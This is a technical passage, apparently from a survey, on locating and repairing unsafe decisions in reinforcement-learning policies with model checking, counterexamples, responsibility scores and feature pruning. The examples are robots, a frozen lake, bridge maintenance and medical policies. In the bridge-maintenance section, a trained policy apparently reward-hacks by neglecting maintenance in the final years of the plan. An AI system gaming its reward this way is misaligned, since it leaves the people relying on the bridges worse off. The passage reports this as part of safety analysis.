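Loops need extra constraints. If two states lead to each other with certainty, constraints 4 and 5 allow p to take any value that is the same in both states, so the solver could report a risk where no path reaches an unsafe state. Wimmer and colleagues prevent this by attaching a number r(s) to each state where this can happen and requiring at least one transition of the selected action to lead to a state with a higher number. Because the numbers can't rise forever in a finite model, some path has to leave the loop. Wimmer and colleagues mark the rising transition with a separate variable, while Ji and Filieri's printed version reuses x(ℓ). Read literally, the printed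 version seems to allow only one transition per selected action in these states, so the original constraints are safer to implement.

On the robot's chain with every weight set to 1, the solver picks two transitions, from s0 to s2 and from s2 to the crash. This gives p(s2) = 0.2 and p(s0) = 0.08. Adding the two transitions through s3 would raise p(s0) to 0.10 but double the size.

The term with ω₀ breaks ties between equally small counterexamples in favour of the more probable one. For this to work, Wimmer and colleagues require the term's coefficient to be below the smallest positive weight. Ji and Filieri instead set ω₀ above the largest weight. With ω₀ just above 1, including a transition of weight 0.1 that raises p(s0) by 0.3 improves the objective, because 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 is more than 0.1. The result is still a valid counterexample, but it may not be the smallest.

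### Keeping the search close to the agent's behaviour

The program searches an MDP, so the solver selects the actions π(s, a) itself, and they may differ from the agent's. To bring them closer, Ji and Filieri set the weight ω(ℓ) to one minus the normalised Q-value of the transition's state and action. A Q-value is the agent's learned estimate of the long-run reward for taking an action in a state. An action with a normalised value of 0.9 adds 0.1 per transition to the objective that the solver minimises, while one with a value of 0.3 adds 0.7. If two violations are the same size, the solver therefore selects the one whose actions the agent is more likely to take.

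The weighting is only a preference, because a single transition of weight 0.7 still adds less to the objective than eight transitions of weight 0.1, even if the agent would never choose the action behind it. For a finished policy, the engineer can make the match exact by setting π(s, a) = 0 for every action except the one the network chooses, or by running the program on the induced chain. Q-values are then unnecessary, and every weight can be 1.

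Ji and Filieri solved their programs with the commercial solver Gurobi on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory. The counterexample counts are averages for each pause in training in which their agent practises on counterexamples:

| Environment | States in the model | Solving time (s), mean ± standard deviation | Counterexamples per pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiscreteGrid | 30 | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 6 |
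| FrozenLake8x8 | 50 | 0.71 ± 0.98 | 11 |
| HybridGrid | 41 | 2.31 ± 3.94 | 19 |
| MarsRover | 149 | 3.87 ± 4.07 | 21 |

These times are short, but they are for small models. Ji and Filieri first merge similar states, and no model in the table has more than 149 states, compared with 27,856 in the chain from Gross's bridge study. In three of the four environments, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some programs took far longer than average. Wimmer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a counterexample of at most a given weight exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. On a large chain, an engineer may have to stop the solver early or use a heuristic, and accept a counterexample that is small but perhaps not the smallest.

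### Blocking clauses

A counterexample shows one way the policy breaks the bound. To get another, Ji and Filieri add a blocking clause, a constraint x(ℓ) = 0 that bans a transition used in an earlier counterexample, and solve the program again. They add these clauses in random order and generate at most a fixed number of counterexamples.

For the robot, a clause that bans the transition from s2 to the crash leaves two paths to the crash, with a total probability of 0.032. This is below the bound λ = 0.05, so the solver finds no solution, which proves that every counterexample for this bound uses the banned transition. With the same clause and a stricter bound of 0.01, the solver finds the path s0, s1, crash, which has probability 0.012. This path adds a second decision to inspect, "fast in s1".

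A clause that bans the move from s0 to s2 would also hide the crashes that happen from s3, because the robot can reach s3 only through s2. For debugging, it makes sense to ban transitions that follow a real choice.

### Taking part in a violation and being responsible for it

A decision is involved in a violation if it lies on a path to an unsafe state, but it is responsible only if another action would have made the violation less likely. If driving slowly in s2 also led to a crash with probability 0.2, the robot's counterexample would be the same, but switching from fast to slow in s2 would not make a crash less likely.

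The comparison needs the danger values p(s) from the check and the expected number of visits to each state, e(s). The visits follow from another system of linear equations:

e(s) = Σ e(s′) · P(s′, s), summed over all states s′, plus 1 if s is the initial state.

If a run can't return to s, then e(s) is simply the probability of reaching it. Now suppose the policy changes in s alone, from its current action to a. Before the change, a run that arrives in s has danger p(s). Afterwards it has danger Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · p(s′), because the policy behaves as before from the next state on. With the safest action, the unsafe probability falls by

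e(s) · [p(s) − minₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · p(s′)].

This is the avoidable risk of the decision in s. For the robot it gives a clear ranking:

| Decision | Expected visits | Danger if fast | Danger if slow | Avoidable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fast in s2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 · 0.20 = 0.080 |
| fast in s3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 · 0.40 = 0.016 |
| fast in s1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.6 · 0.01 = 0.006 |

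The danger of driving slowly in s2 is 0.05 here, not the minimum of 0.01, because the robot still drives fast if it reaches s3. Changing the decision in s2 lowers the unsafe probability to 0.032, which meets the bound. Changing both other decisions would only lower it to 0.090. Neither danger value nor number of visits alone would rank s2 first, because s3 has the highest danger value and s1 has the most visits.

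Some next states in the formula may be missing from the chain, because COOL-MC follows only the actions that the policy takes. The engineer then has to run the builder from those states as well. The ranking also doesn't account for any extra time the safest action takes or any reward it loses.

### When the ranking is exact

The formula is exact if the policy changes in one state and a run can't return to that state. If a run can return, the new action also affects how often it does. Suppose the current action in a state crashes with probability 0.1, returns to the same state with probability 0.5, and reaches the goal otherwise. The state's danger value is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and a run that starts there visits it twice on average. Another action never crashes, but returns with probability 0.9. The formula gives a reduction of 2 · (0.2 − 0.9 · 0.2) = 2 · 0.02 = 0.04, but switching to this action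 removes the whole 0.2. A run visits the state ten times on average under the new action, and using that number instead of two gives the correct reduction, 10 · 0.02 = 0.2.

The same formula gives the exact reduction for any set of changes if we replace the safest actions with the new actions and the old policy's visits with the new policy's. The ranking uses the old policy's visits, so it is least reliable when a change sends runs to very different parts of the model. A positive score still means that the change reduces the risk, and checking the changed chain gives the exact amount.

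For the same reason, the scores of several decisions need not add up to the difference between the policy's unsafe probability and the minimum. The robot's scores do add up to this difference, 0.112 − 0.01 = 0.102, because both actions in s2 lead to s3 with probability 0.1. If driving slowly in s2 never led to s3, the avoidable risk in s2 would be 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.100. The three scores would then sum to 0.122, more than the unsafe probability of 0.112, because crashes from s3 would count twice.

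The sum can also be too low. Suppose s2 had a third action, a detour to a new state where the current policy would crash with probability 0.3 but a different action would avoid crashing altogether. The detour looks worse than driving fast, which has a crash probability of 0.25, and the new state's score is zero because the policy never visits it. Yet taking the detour and then the safe action would reduce the crash probability from s2 to zero.

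### The frozen lake

In their 2022 paper on COOL-MC, Gross and his co-authors mapped the probability of reaching the goal, a frisbee, from each state of the frozen lake. The standard lake is a four-by-four grid, with states numbered from 0 in the top left corner to 15, where the frisbee is. States 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes. Each move takes the agent ahead or to either side with equal probability.

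The map shows that the agent reaches state 9 with probability 1 and chooses "down" there. If it slips sideways to state 10, its probability of reaching the frisbee falls to 0.76. From state 10 it can slip upward to state 6, where the policy chooses "left" and the agent can fall into the water. The choice in state 6 therefore looks like the one to fix.

Every fall under the trained policy involves moving left in state 6, but no other action there would be safer. State 6 lies between two holes, so moving left or right ends in the water with probability 1/3, and moving up or down with probability 2/3. The policy's earlier choices can't be improved either. In states 9 and 10, every other action can send the agent straight into a hole. Solving the equations for the whole map gives a maximum probability of 14/17 for reaching the frisbee. Any policy that always finishes therefore falls into the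 water with probability at least 3/17, or about 0.176, and the trained policy's reported figure is 0.18.

The agent can still become unsafe after "down" succeeds, although Gross and his co-authors write that it stays safe for the rest of the run. The move takes it to state 13, which has a danger value of about 0.12, and from there it can slip back up to state 9.

An agent that always chooses "up" stays in the top row forever and avoids the water completely, so the minimum unsafe probability over all policies is 0. The ranking gives these decisions no avoidable risk because all states in the top row have the same danger value. This is helpful here, since an agent that always chooses "up" never reaches the frisbee. A requirement for this task should also include a minimum probability of reaching the goal.

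### Compressing the decisions into a tree

A list of thousands of decisions is hard to read even in the right order. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) compresses it into a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the state and action. The paper defines the importance of a state as the probability that a run visits it, given that the run reaches the target. For the robot, the importance is 1 for s0, 0.89 for s2, 0.18 for s3 and 0.11 for s1. State s0 comes first even though the robot has no choice there, because importance measures only how likely these runs are to visit a state.

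Brázdil and colleagues start with a policy for the MDP that reaches the target with almost the maximum probability. They simulate 10,000 runs that reach the target and add each state, with its good and bad actions, to the training data once for every run that visits it, so important states have more influence on the decision tree. They then search for the strongest pruning that keeps the policy's probability of reaching the target within 1% of the optimum.

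| Model | State–action list (states) | Binary decision diagram (nodes) | Decision tree (nodes) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| firewire, a network protocol | 479,834 | 4,233 | 1 | 0% |
| investor, a share-trading model | 28,151 | 783 | 27 | 0.886% |
| zeroconf, a protocol for choosing network addresses | 60,463 | 409 | 7 | 0.106% |
| mer, a protocol for sharing resources | 1,887 | 619 | 17 | 0% |
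| mer with about 10¹³ states | 1,894 | 646 | 19 | 0.692% |

A binary decision diagram represents the same list as a compact graph over single bits, which makes it hard for people to read. The full MDP did not fit in memory for the two mer models, so their lists come from a method that explores only the most important states.

The tree for firewire has only one node. The full list has 479,834 states, but every available action leads to the target with probability 1, so no choice is responsible for reaching it. The mer tree identifies a step where the scheduler can wrongly grant a user access to a resource. The violation occurs only later, when the user uses that access, so an engineer who inspected only the last action before a failure would miss the cause.

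Without the weights, the investor tree grew from 27 to 37 nodes, while the tree for the largest mer model shrank from 19 to 17. For a trained policy, the tree can be learned from the network's choices in the induced chain. It would describe what the policy does on the way to a crash, but not which choices to change. Weighting the training data by avoidable risk might help identify those choices, though this isn't one of the six variants that Brázdil and colleagues compared.

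### Mutating the policy's decisions

Without an environment model, an engineer can use simulated runs to estimate which decisions matter. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) does this with spectrum-based fault localisation, a software-testing technique that ranks lines of code by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones.

Their method treats the policy as a black box. In each simulated run, it picks some of the visited states at random and replaces the policy's action there with a default, such as repeating the previous action. A user-defined condition then marks the run as passed or failed. For every state, the method counts the runs in which the policy's action remained and the runs in which the default replaced it, split by outcome. Pouget and colleagues combine four formulas for turning the counts into a score. One of them is the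 Ochiai measure,

kept_fail / √((kept_fail + replaced_fail) · (kept_fail + kept_pass)).

Suppose the robot's default is "slow", the method replaces half of the decisions, and a run fails if it ends in a crash. Of 1,000 runs that enter s2, about 500 keep "fast", and 115 of these crash. Of the other 500, which use "slow", 15 crash. The Ochiai score for s2 is 115 / √(130 · 500) = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.65 for s3 and 0.12 for s1.

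So the Ochiai score puts s3 before s2, the reverse of the ranking by avoidable risk, and the other three formulas also put s3 first. Because the counts include only runs that visit the state, the score measures how much a decision matters once the robot is there. It doesn't reflect that the robot reaches s3 in only 4% of runs. To choose what to repair first, an engineer would also have to account for how often the robot visits each state.

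Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings by keeping a policy's action in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. In grid worlds, a pole-balancing task and Atari games, these simplified policies earned about as much reward as the originals or slightly less, often while using the default action in 90% of states. Ranking states only by how often they were visited didn't work well. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the pole is usually near the centre, but the policy's decisions matter most when it is close to falling.

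This is evidence that a few decisions often account for most of the reward. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a rare crash may hardly affect the average reward. The result also depends on the default action, which may be no safer than the action it replaces.

Two later methods use the same kind of test. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) replaces the correlation-based scores with causal ones and recovers reward about as well in a grid world with lava. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks groups of decisions, arguing that this describes the importance of states more accurately than scoring decisions one at a time. Grouping could help when two decisions matter only together, like the detour and the decision after it in the earlier example.

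### Degrees of responsibility

Another group of methods starts from formal definitions of causation. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) adapts the notions of cause, responsibility and blame to probabilistic counterexamples to find the states and actions that contribute most to a violation. In the underlying definition by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, a decision's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that decision.

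Applied directly to the robot's decisions, the definition gives s2 a responsibility of 1 for breaking the bound of 0.05, because changing s2 alone is enough to meet it. The decisions in s1 and s3 get 0, because there is no set of other changes after which the bound is still broken and changing s1 or s3 would meet it. With a bound of 0.02, the robot has to slow down in both s2 and s3, so each gets 1/2. The degree of responsibility therefore shows which decisions matter for a particular bound, while avoidable risk shows how much they change the probability.

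The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives scores that add up to the total reduction. It averages each decision's contribution over all orders in which the changes could happen. In the altered example where driving slowly in s2 avoids s3, changing s2 lowers the unsafe probability by 0.100 if it happens first and by 0.084 if it happens after s3, for an average of 0.092. Changing s3 lowers it by 0.016 if it happens first and by nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.008. The shares add up to 0.100, the reduction from changing both. An exact calculation can take a lot of computation because it considers every subset of decisions, and 30 decisions already have more than a billion subsets.

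*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) uses the Shapley value to assign responsibility to states for a single bad run in systems without probabilities. Under one of its definitions, an algorithm can tell in polynomial time whether a state has any responsibility for failing to reach a goal, but all responsible states get the same amount, so this doesn't show which to fix first. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works with probabilities but assigns responsibility to players. A single policy is one player, so comparing its decisions would require treating each state as a separate player.

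### Where localisation fails

Smallest counterexamples are often not unique, and the one a solver returns may omit the state where switching to a safer action would add the least time. Suppose states A, B and C each contribute 0.03 to a total unsafe probability of 0.09, and the bound is 0.05. Any two of them form a smallest counterexample, and any successful repair has to change at least two. If the solver returns A and B, an engineer may change both. But if the safer action adds 10 minutes in A, 10 in B and only 1 in C, this repair adds 20 minutes, while changing A and C would add 11.

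A smallest counterexample can omit a decision that every repair must change. With a bound of 0.02, the robot's smallest counterexample is still the path s0, s2, crash. Slowing down in s2 lowers the unsafe probability to 0.032, and slowing down in s1 as well lowers it to 0.026. Only a change in s3 can bring it below the bound, and s3 isn't in the counterexample. Checking again after the first change would reveal s3, because the next counterexample includes the crashes from that state. Engineers can therefore expect to either repeat the search after each change or use blocking clauses to collect several counterexamples before they start.

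A harder case is risk spread across thousands of slightly unsafe decisions. If 10,000 decisions each have an avoidable risk of 0.00001 and these risks are additive, reducing the total from 0.1 to 0.05 means changing 5,000 decisions, however they are ranked. Wimmer and colleagues note that even a critical subsystem much smaller than the full model may be too large to debug by hand. They therefore minimise the number of PRISM commands instead of states, since one command can produce thousands of transitions.

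A PRISM command describes the environment, not the network. For a policy, the labels in the program can stand for groups of decisions, such as "fast on wet floor", which covers s2 and s3. The solver then looks for the smallest set of groups that together break the bound. For the robot with λ = 0.05, one group, with a probability of 0.10, is enough. If a few groups are also enough for a large policy, the weak decisions probably have a common cause. If it takes hundreds, retraining is likely to be more practical than changing decisions one at a time.

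## Explaining unsafe decisions by the features of the state

When many unsafe decisions share a cause, that cause is often how the policy uses its inputs. The network receives each state as a list of numbers, or features, such as the condition of a bridge or the amount of fuel in a tank. It may ignore a feature that matters for safety or respond to it wrongly, and either fault can affect thousands of states.

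Pruning, lumping and remapping all change the value that the network receives for a feature. The engineer then rebuilds the induced chain with the actions that the network now chooses, since these can lead to states that the old chain doesn't contain, and recomputes the unsafe probability. The environment model stays the same, so a wet floor is just as slippery when the network receives the value for "dry". Any change in the unsafe probability therefore comes from changed decisions.

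Permutation importance and gradient saliency measure how sensitive the network's output is to each feature. They don't measure whether a changed output would make the system more or less safe, so relating them to the unsafe probability takes an extra step.

### Pruning an input

Pruning a feature means setting all the weights that lead from its input to zero. The rest of the network then behaves as if the feature were always zero. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined pruning with model checking in a method called VERINTER:

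1. Build the policy's induced chain and compute the probability of interest.
2. Prune one input.
3. Build a new chain with the pruned network and compute the probability again.
4. Compare the two results.

Suppose the delivery robot's network has two inputs, "wet" and "near the edge", each of which is 0 or 1. The table gives the unsafe probability of three policies when "wet" has its true value and when it is fixed:

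| Policy | True value | Always 0 (dry) | Always 1 (wet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fast | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Slow on wet floor, fast on dry | 0.016 | 0.112 | 0.010 |
| Fast on wet floor, slow on dry | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.112 |

Pruning produces the "always 0" column. The trained policy always drives fast, and its probability stays at 0.112. Driving slowly in any state would have lowered it, so pruning changed no decisions, which shows that the policy ignores the floor. The second policy's probability rises from 0.016 to 0.112, so it relies on the input for safety. The third policy becomes safer without the input, so the fault lies in its response to wet floors.

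An unchanged probability is weaker evidence in a larger model, because pruning may make some decisions safer and others more dangerous. Comparing the actions before and after pruning shows whether this has happened.

The result also depends on which floor condition zero represents. If the engineer had used 0 for a wet floor and 1 for a dry one, pruning would give the values in the last column. The second policy's probability would fall slightly, from 0.016 to 0.010, and the input would look mildly harmful even though it prevents most of the crashes. Trying several fixed values avoids this mistake.

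Gross and Spieker pruned one feature in each of five environments. In a collision-avoidance task, removing the feature x lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, removing one feature lowered the probability of crossing from 0.99 to 0.98. Pruning didn't change the results in the other three environments. In one of these, a taxi still completed two jobs with probability 1 without the passenger's x-coordinate.

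Pruning a feature can have no effect because another feature carries the same information. If the second robot policy had two moisture sensors and drove slowly when either detected water, pruning one sensor would leave the probability at 0.016, while pruning both would raise it to 0.112. An engineer should therefore also prune related features together.

VERINTER can remove individual weights instead of whole inputs. In the taxi task, Gross and Spieker could remove more first-layer weights without losing safety by starting with the smallest than by choosing at random. But pruning didn't have a steady effect. With about 42% of the first layer removed, the probability of completing two jobs rose slightly, which must have been a recovery from an earlier drop because the unpruned policy already completed both jobs with probability 1.

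### Inputs that never occur in training

Pruning can create inputs that the network never received in training. In state s3, where the robot is near the edge on a wet floor, setting "wet" to 0 produces "dry, near the edge", a combination that doesn't exist in the model. Training doesn't determine which action the network chooses for this input. If the second policy happened to drive slowly for it, pruning would raise the policy's unsafe probability to 0.096 instead of 0.112.

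The platelet study shows how this can make a result hard to interpret. Gross pruned the policy's inputs, which include the stock at each remaining shelf life, from x1 (one day left) to x5 (five days left). Removing x5 raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, from 0.029 to about 0.33. Removing x4 raised it by 883%, to about 0.29. Removing x1, x2 or the day of the week lowered it by up to 30%. Removing x1 had the largest effect on the probability that the store fills up, raising it by 37%.

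Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on information about fresh stock to prevent shortages. But the direction of the change is surprising, because without x5 the stock looks smaller than it is, so a sensible policy would order more and run out less often. On Sundays and Mondays, x5 is normally zero because the policy can't order at weekends. On other days it is zero only if the policy ordered nothing the day before, so the pruned network may often receive unfamiliar inputs.

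Unavailable actions are another possible explanation. The model doesn't allow an order that would overfill the store. If the simulator replaces such an order with the first available action, as it does in the bridge study, the pruned policy would order nothing whenever it tried to order too much, and could then run out of stock.

Pruning the input for pending orders changed neither probability. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to get enough information from the stock itself. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, each order arrives as x5 before the policy makes its next ordering decision, so the input for pending orders adds no information to x5 at that point.

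### Lumping and remapping

Remapping replaces a feature's true value with another value that the engineer chooses. Gross and his co-authors included it in the 2022 version of COOL-MC. If i is the value of the feature, q is the rest of the state and μ is the replacement rule, the modified policy is

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

For example, a taxi's policy can receive the value 6 for every fuel level from 6 to 10. This tests how the policy would perform with a smaller "virtual" tank.

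Lumping divides a feature's values into bins. The bridge study uses one representative value for each bin, which is a special case of remapping. The 2022 paper's stricter version, described earlier for an imprecise fuel gauge, gives a lowest and a highest probability instead. If the second robot policy couldn't distinguish wet floor from dry, these bounds would be 0.01 and 0.112. Using a single representative value gives one result within these bounds, possibly at either end.

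In the maintenance study, Gross lumped the condition ratings of bridge 1, which run from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), into three groups. The policy received 2 for ratings 0–3, 5 for ratings 4–6 and 7 for ratings 7–9. The probability that any bridge fails changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so this policy doesn't need the exact rating of bridge 1 to keep its current level of safety.

Gross also suggests using three or five levels in the model, to speed up training and checking. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the model still used all ten levels to calculate how the bridge deteriorates. A model with only three levels would not record how close a bridge is to the next level. A better policy might also use the exact ratings, since the minimum failure probability is 0.

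### Feeding the policy a false date

The bridge policy's inputs include the current year of a 20-year plan. Gross replaced years 0, 4, 8 and 12 with 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 with 17, and so on, so that the policy always acted as if it were in the last four years. This raised the failure probability from 0.0355 to 0.0754. According to Gross, remapping the years to any of the other four-year periods gave the same result as the baseline.

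The replacement is well designed because it preserves each year's position in the four-year budget cycle. The policy takes that position as a separate input, so the year and the position still agree. Some combinations may still be unusual, such as new bridges in year 16.

Gross interprets the result as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that the designer didn't intend. This is plausible because a bridge without maintenance loses at most one rating level a year in the model. A bridge rated 5 or higher therefore can't fail in the last four years, and maintaining it then only lowers the reward. But saving money this way would leave a city that still uses its bridges after year 20 with bridges in worse condition.

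The figure of 0.0754 doesn't measure how much of the actual risk comes from the last four years. To find that, an engineer can compute the probability of a failure during those years in the original chain, or add up the avoidable risk of the decisions made in those years.

In a second test, Gross fixed the input for the position in the budget cycle and computed the probability of using up the budget:

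| Position that the policy receives | Probability of using up the budget |
| --- | --- |
| True position | 1.17 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Always 0 (start of cycle) | 1.43 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Always 1 | 1.49 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Always 2 | 4.89 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Always 3 (end of cycle) | 4.16 · 10⁻⁷ |

Gross concludes that the policy responds to the cycle but hasn't learned to spend more just before the budget refills. The differences show that the input affects spending. However, all the probabilities are below 5 in a million, and unlike the first test, this one gives the policy contradictory inputs, such as year 5 with the position that belongs to year 7, so it is weaker evidence about how the policy normally behaves.

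### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency measures how much the network's output changes per unit of a feature. For feature fᵢ in a state with observation o, it is the absolute value of the derivative,

|∂π(o) / ∂fᵢ|,

where π(o) stands for the network's numerical output, not the action it selects. Gross averaged this value over 22,394 states of the bridge policy's chain. In the table, the last column multiplies each average by the feature's range, as a rough measure of the effect of moving across the whole scale:

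| Feature | Mean gradient | Range | Mean × range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2.530 | 20 | 50.6 |
| Position in budget cycle | 2.410 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 2.089 | 9 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 1.457 | 10 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 1.278 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0.882 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Initialisation flag | 0.636 | 1 | 0.6 |

Raw gradients depend on the units of the features. If the year were measured in months, its gradient would be a twelfth as large, although the policy would be the same. The position in the budget cycle ranks second by mean gradient, but sixth after correcting for each feature's range. The correction assumes that the network receives the features in these units, and is approximate because the gradient varies along the scale.

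The three bridge conditions use the same scale, so their gradients are comparable. Gross also computed the averages separately for states where one bridge was in poor condition (0–3) and the other two were at 5 or higher. When bridge 1 was in poor condition, its rating had the largest gradient, 2.741. When bridge 2 was in poor condition, bridge 1's rating still had the largest gradient, 1.433, compared with 1.112 for bridge 2's rating. When bridge 3 was in poor condition, its rating ranked only sixth, at 1.227.

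Gross describes this as a bias towards bridge 1 and a possible gap in how the policy handles bridge 3. But a small gradient doesn't prove that the policy ignores a bridge. If the policy firmly chooses to replace bridge 2 at every rating from 0 to 3, small changes in the rating hardly affect its output. The three bridges in the model also differ, so a good policy might not treat them equally.

The lumping result is another reason for caution, because removing most of the detail from bridge 1's rating barely changed the failure probability, even though that rating has the largest gradient of the three. A more direct test for neglect would replace bridge 2's poor ratings with good ones in the policy's input and recompute the failure probability. If the probability hardly changed, the policy would be making little use of the poor ratings.

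### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how often changing a feature's value changes the policy's action. It shuffles the feature's values across states, keeps the other features fixed, and counts how often the action changes in each state.

The robot in the earlier example drives slowly only on wet floor. In s1, s2 and s3, "wet" has the values 0, 1 and 1. Randomly shuffling these values gives s1 a 1 with probability 2/3, so its action changes with that probability. In s2 and s3, the action changes with probability 1/3. The feature therefore has the highest score in s1, where the changed action makes the robot safer.

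To measure the effect on risk, an engineer can have the robot draw a random value for "wet" each time it makes a decision. This makes the policy stochastic, which the model checker can handle. If the value is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, the unsafe probability rises from 0.016 to 0.044.

In the sepsis study, Gross applied pruning and permutation to the policy's clinical inputs. Pruning the total fluid dose from the previous four hours caused the largest drop in survival, and permutation ranked the same input first in 93.4% of the states. Gross warns that the policy may base each dose mainly on the previous dose instead of the patient's condition, and might fail where the previous dose and the patient's condition are less closely related than in the training data.

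This is a reasonable warning about using the policy elsewhere, but it doesn't show an unsafe decision in the model, where the policy already achieves the highest possible survival probability. The network can use any measurement that helps it tell the model's patient groups apart, even one with no medical significance. Changing one measurement usually creates a patient who isn't in the model. The size of the change also depends on the units. If the fluid dose is in millilitres and the network receives the raw number, setting it to zero could be a much larger change than setting a severity score to zero.

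### Explanations over time

A feature can be important at the start of a run and irrelevant later. In *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* (2025), Gross and Spieker combined feature rankings with temporal logic to study such changes. Gross applies the method in the sepsis and platelet studies, where COOL-MC labels each state of the induced chain with the feature whose permutation changes the action most often. Storm can then evaluate PCTL queries about these labels.

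For the sepsis policy, Gross computed a probability of 1.0 that a patient reaches a state where the previous fluid dose is the most important feature. This adds little to the figure of 93.4%, because a single such state during the whole treatment is enough. It would be more useful to know how many patients die without ever leaving such states:

P=? [imp_input_4hourly U died].

U stands for "until", so the formula gives the probability that the fluid dose remains the most important feature until the patient dies. Comparing this with the same probability for survival would show whether reliance on this feature is more common among patients who die.

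For the platelet policy, Gross computed the expected number of steps until each feature first becomes the most important one. The oldest stock, x1, is the most important in the initial state. The day of the week first becomes the most important after 3.02 steps on average, x5 after about 10.7 and x3 after 20.85. Gross also proposes a query for the probability of reaching a Friday on which the day of the week isn't the most important feature. Such a Friday could be a problem because the policy can't order again until Monday, but the day may still influence the policy's decision when another feature ranks higher.

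Pending orders first become the most important feature after about 9.5 steps, although pruning them had no effect on either probability. Permutation importance may reflect changes in states where the only available action is to wait for demand. Restricting the labels to states with more than one available action would remove this source of error.

### Co-activation graphs

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, analyzed the neurons inside the network, whereas the methods so far relate inputs to actions or risk. They recorded every neuron's activation in a set of states and built a graph with neurons as nodes, weighting each connection by the correlation between the two neurons' activations. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, gives a high score to neurons with strong connections to other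 high-scoring neurons. The scores of the input neurons then rank the features.

A second algorithm, Louvain, divides the graph into groups of closely connected neurons. Its modularity score measures how much stronger the connections are within groups than expected by chance.

Gross and Spieker's taxi policy satisfied two requirements, to finish one job and to finish two, and they used model checking to collect the states for each. They also divided the 206 states for the two-job requirement into critical and non-critical, counting a state as critical if the network's highest and lowest Q-values differed by at least 100.

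| Set of states | Number | Most important features | Modularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One job | 12 | fuel, destination's x-coordinate, jobs completed | 0.29 |
| Two jobs | 206 | destination, jobs completed | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, critical | 22 | destination, passenger on board | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, non-critical | 184 | destination, taxi's x-coordinate | 0.23 |

The neuron groups for one and two jobs overlapped by about 97%, and those for critical and non-critical states by about 93%, so the network seems to use much the same structure in all of these cases. In a second environment, with a cleaning robot, the groups for two requirements overlapped by 95% and the feature rankings were identical.

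As a check, Gross and Spieker pruned the top-ranked features and verified the taxi policy again. The probability of finishing one job fell from 1 to 0, and the probability of finishing two fell from 1 to 0.25. The second result makes sense if the taxi always takes its second passenger to the same one of four possible destinations.

This shows that the top features matter as a group, but not that the ranking is accurate, because Gross and Spieker report no comparison with pruning the same number of lower-ranked features. The set of 12 states is also very small for estimating correlations. The first passenger's destination is always the same, so the destination can vary within this set only after the first job is finished, and a few final states may determine its rank.

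Correlation between neurons doesn't establish that one of them influences the action, and the taxi policy already satisfied both requirements. Comparing the graph for the states in a critical subsystem with the graph for the rest of the chain would be more useful for debugging. Any feature that ranks much higher in the subsystem would be a good candidate for pruning.

### Restricting a test to a critical subsystem

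A global average can obscure the few states where most of the risk is concentrated. Suppose 20 of a chain's 10,000 states account for nearly all of the avoidable risk. If the policy's action depends on "wet" in those 20 states and on position everywhere else, permutation will rank position first in 99.8% of the states, even though repairing the policy would require changing how it responds to "wet".

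Restricting the test to a critical subsystem solves this problem. For pruning, lumping and remapping, the procedure is:

1. Find a critical subsystem of the policy's induced chain and mark its states.
2. Give the network the changed feature value only in these states, and the true value everywhere else.
3. Rebuild the full chain and recompute the unsafe probability.

The robot policy that drives fast on wet floors and slowly on dry floors has an unsafe probability of 0.106. Its critical subsystem for the bound of 0.05 is again s0, s2 and crash, so the only decision to test is the one in s2. Setting "wet" to 0 only in s2 makes the robot drive slowly there and lowers the probability to 0.026. Setting it to 0 everywhere lowers the probability to 0.010, so the response to "wet" in s2 accounts for 0.080 of the total 0.096 reduction.

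The engineer can average saliency and permutation importance over the marked states, weighting each state by its avoidable risk. The bridge study similarly reports separate averages for bridges in poor condition, although Gross selected those states by their ratings rather than by their contribution to the failure probability.

The replacement values for a permuted feature should come from the whole chain. If every state with a choice in the subsystem has a wet floor, shuffling "wet" among only these states changes nothing, so the feature appears to have no importance.

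## Correcting single decisions without retraining

Once the engineer knows which decisions carry the avoidable risk, the simplest repair is to override them. A patch does this with a table that maps states to actions, leaving the network's weights unchanged. If the current state is in the table, the system takes the action listed there. Otherwise, it takes the network's action.

### The patching procedure

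The engineer first confirms that the minimum unsafe probability is within the bound, then repeats four steps:

1. Check the policy, including any patch, and stop if its unsafe probability is at most λ.
2. Rank the decisions by avoidable risk and take the highest. If none has any avoidable risk, stop without a repair.
3. Add that state to the patch, with its safest available action.
4. Rebuild the chain and return to step 1.

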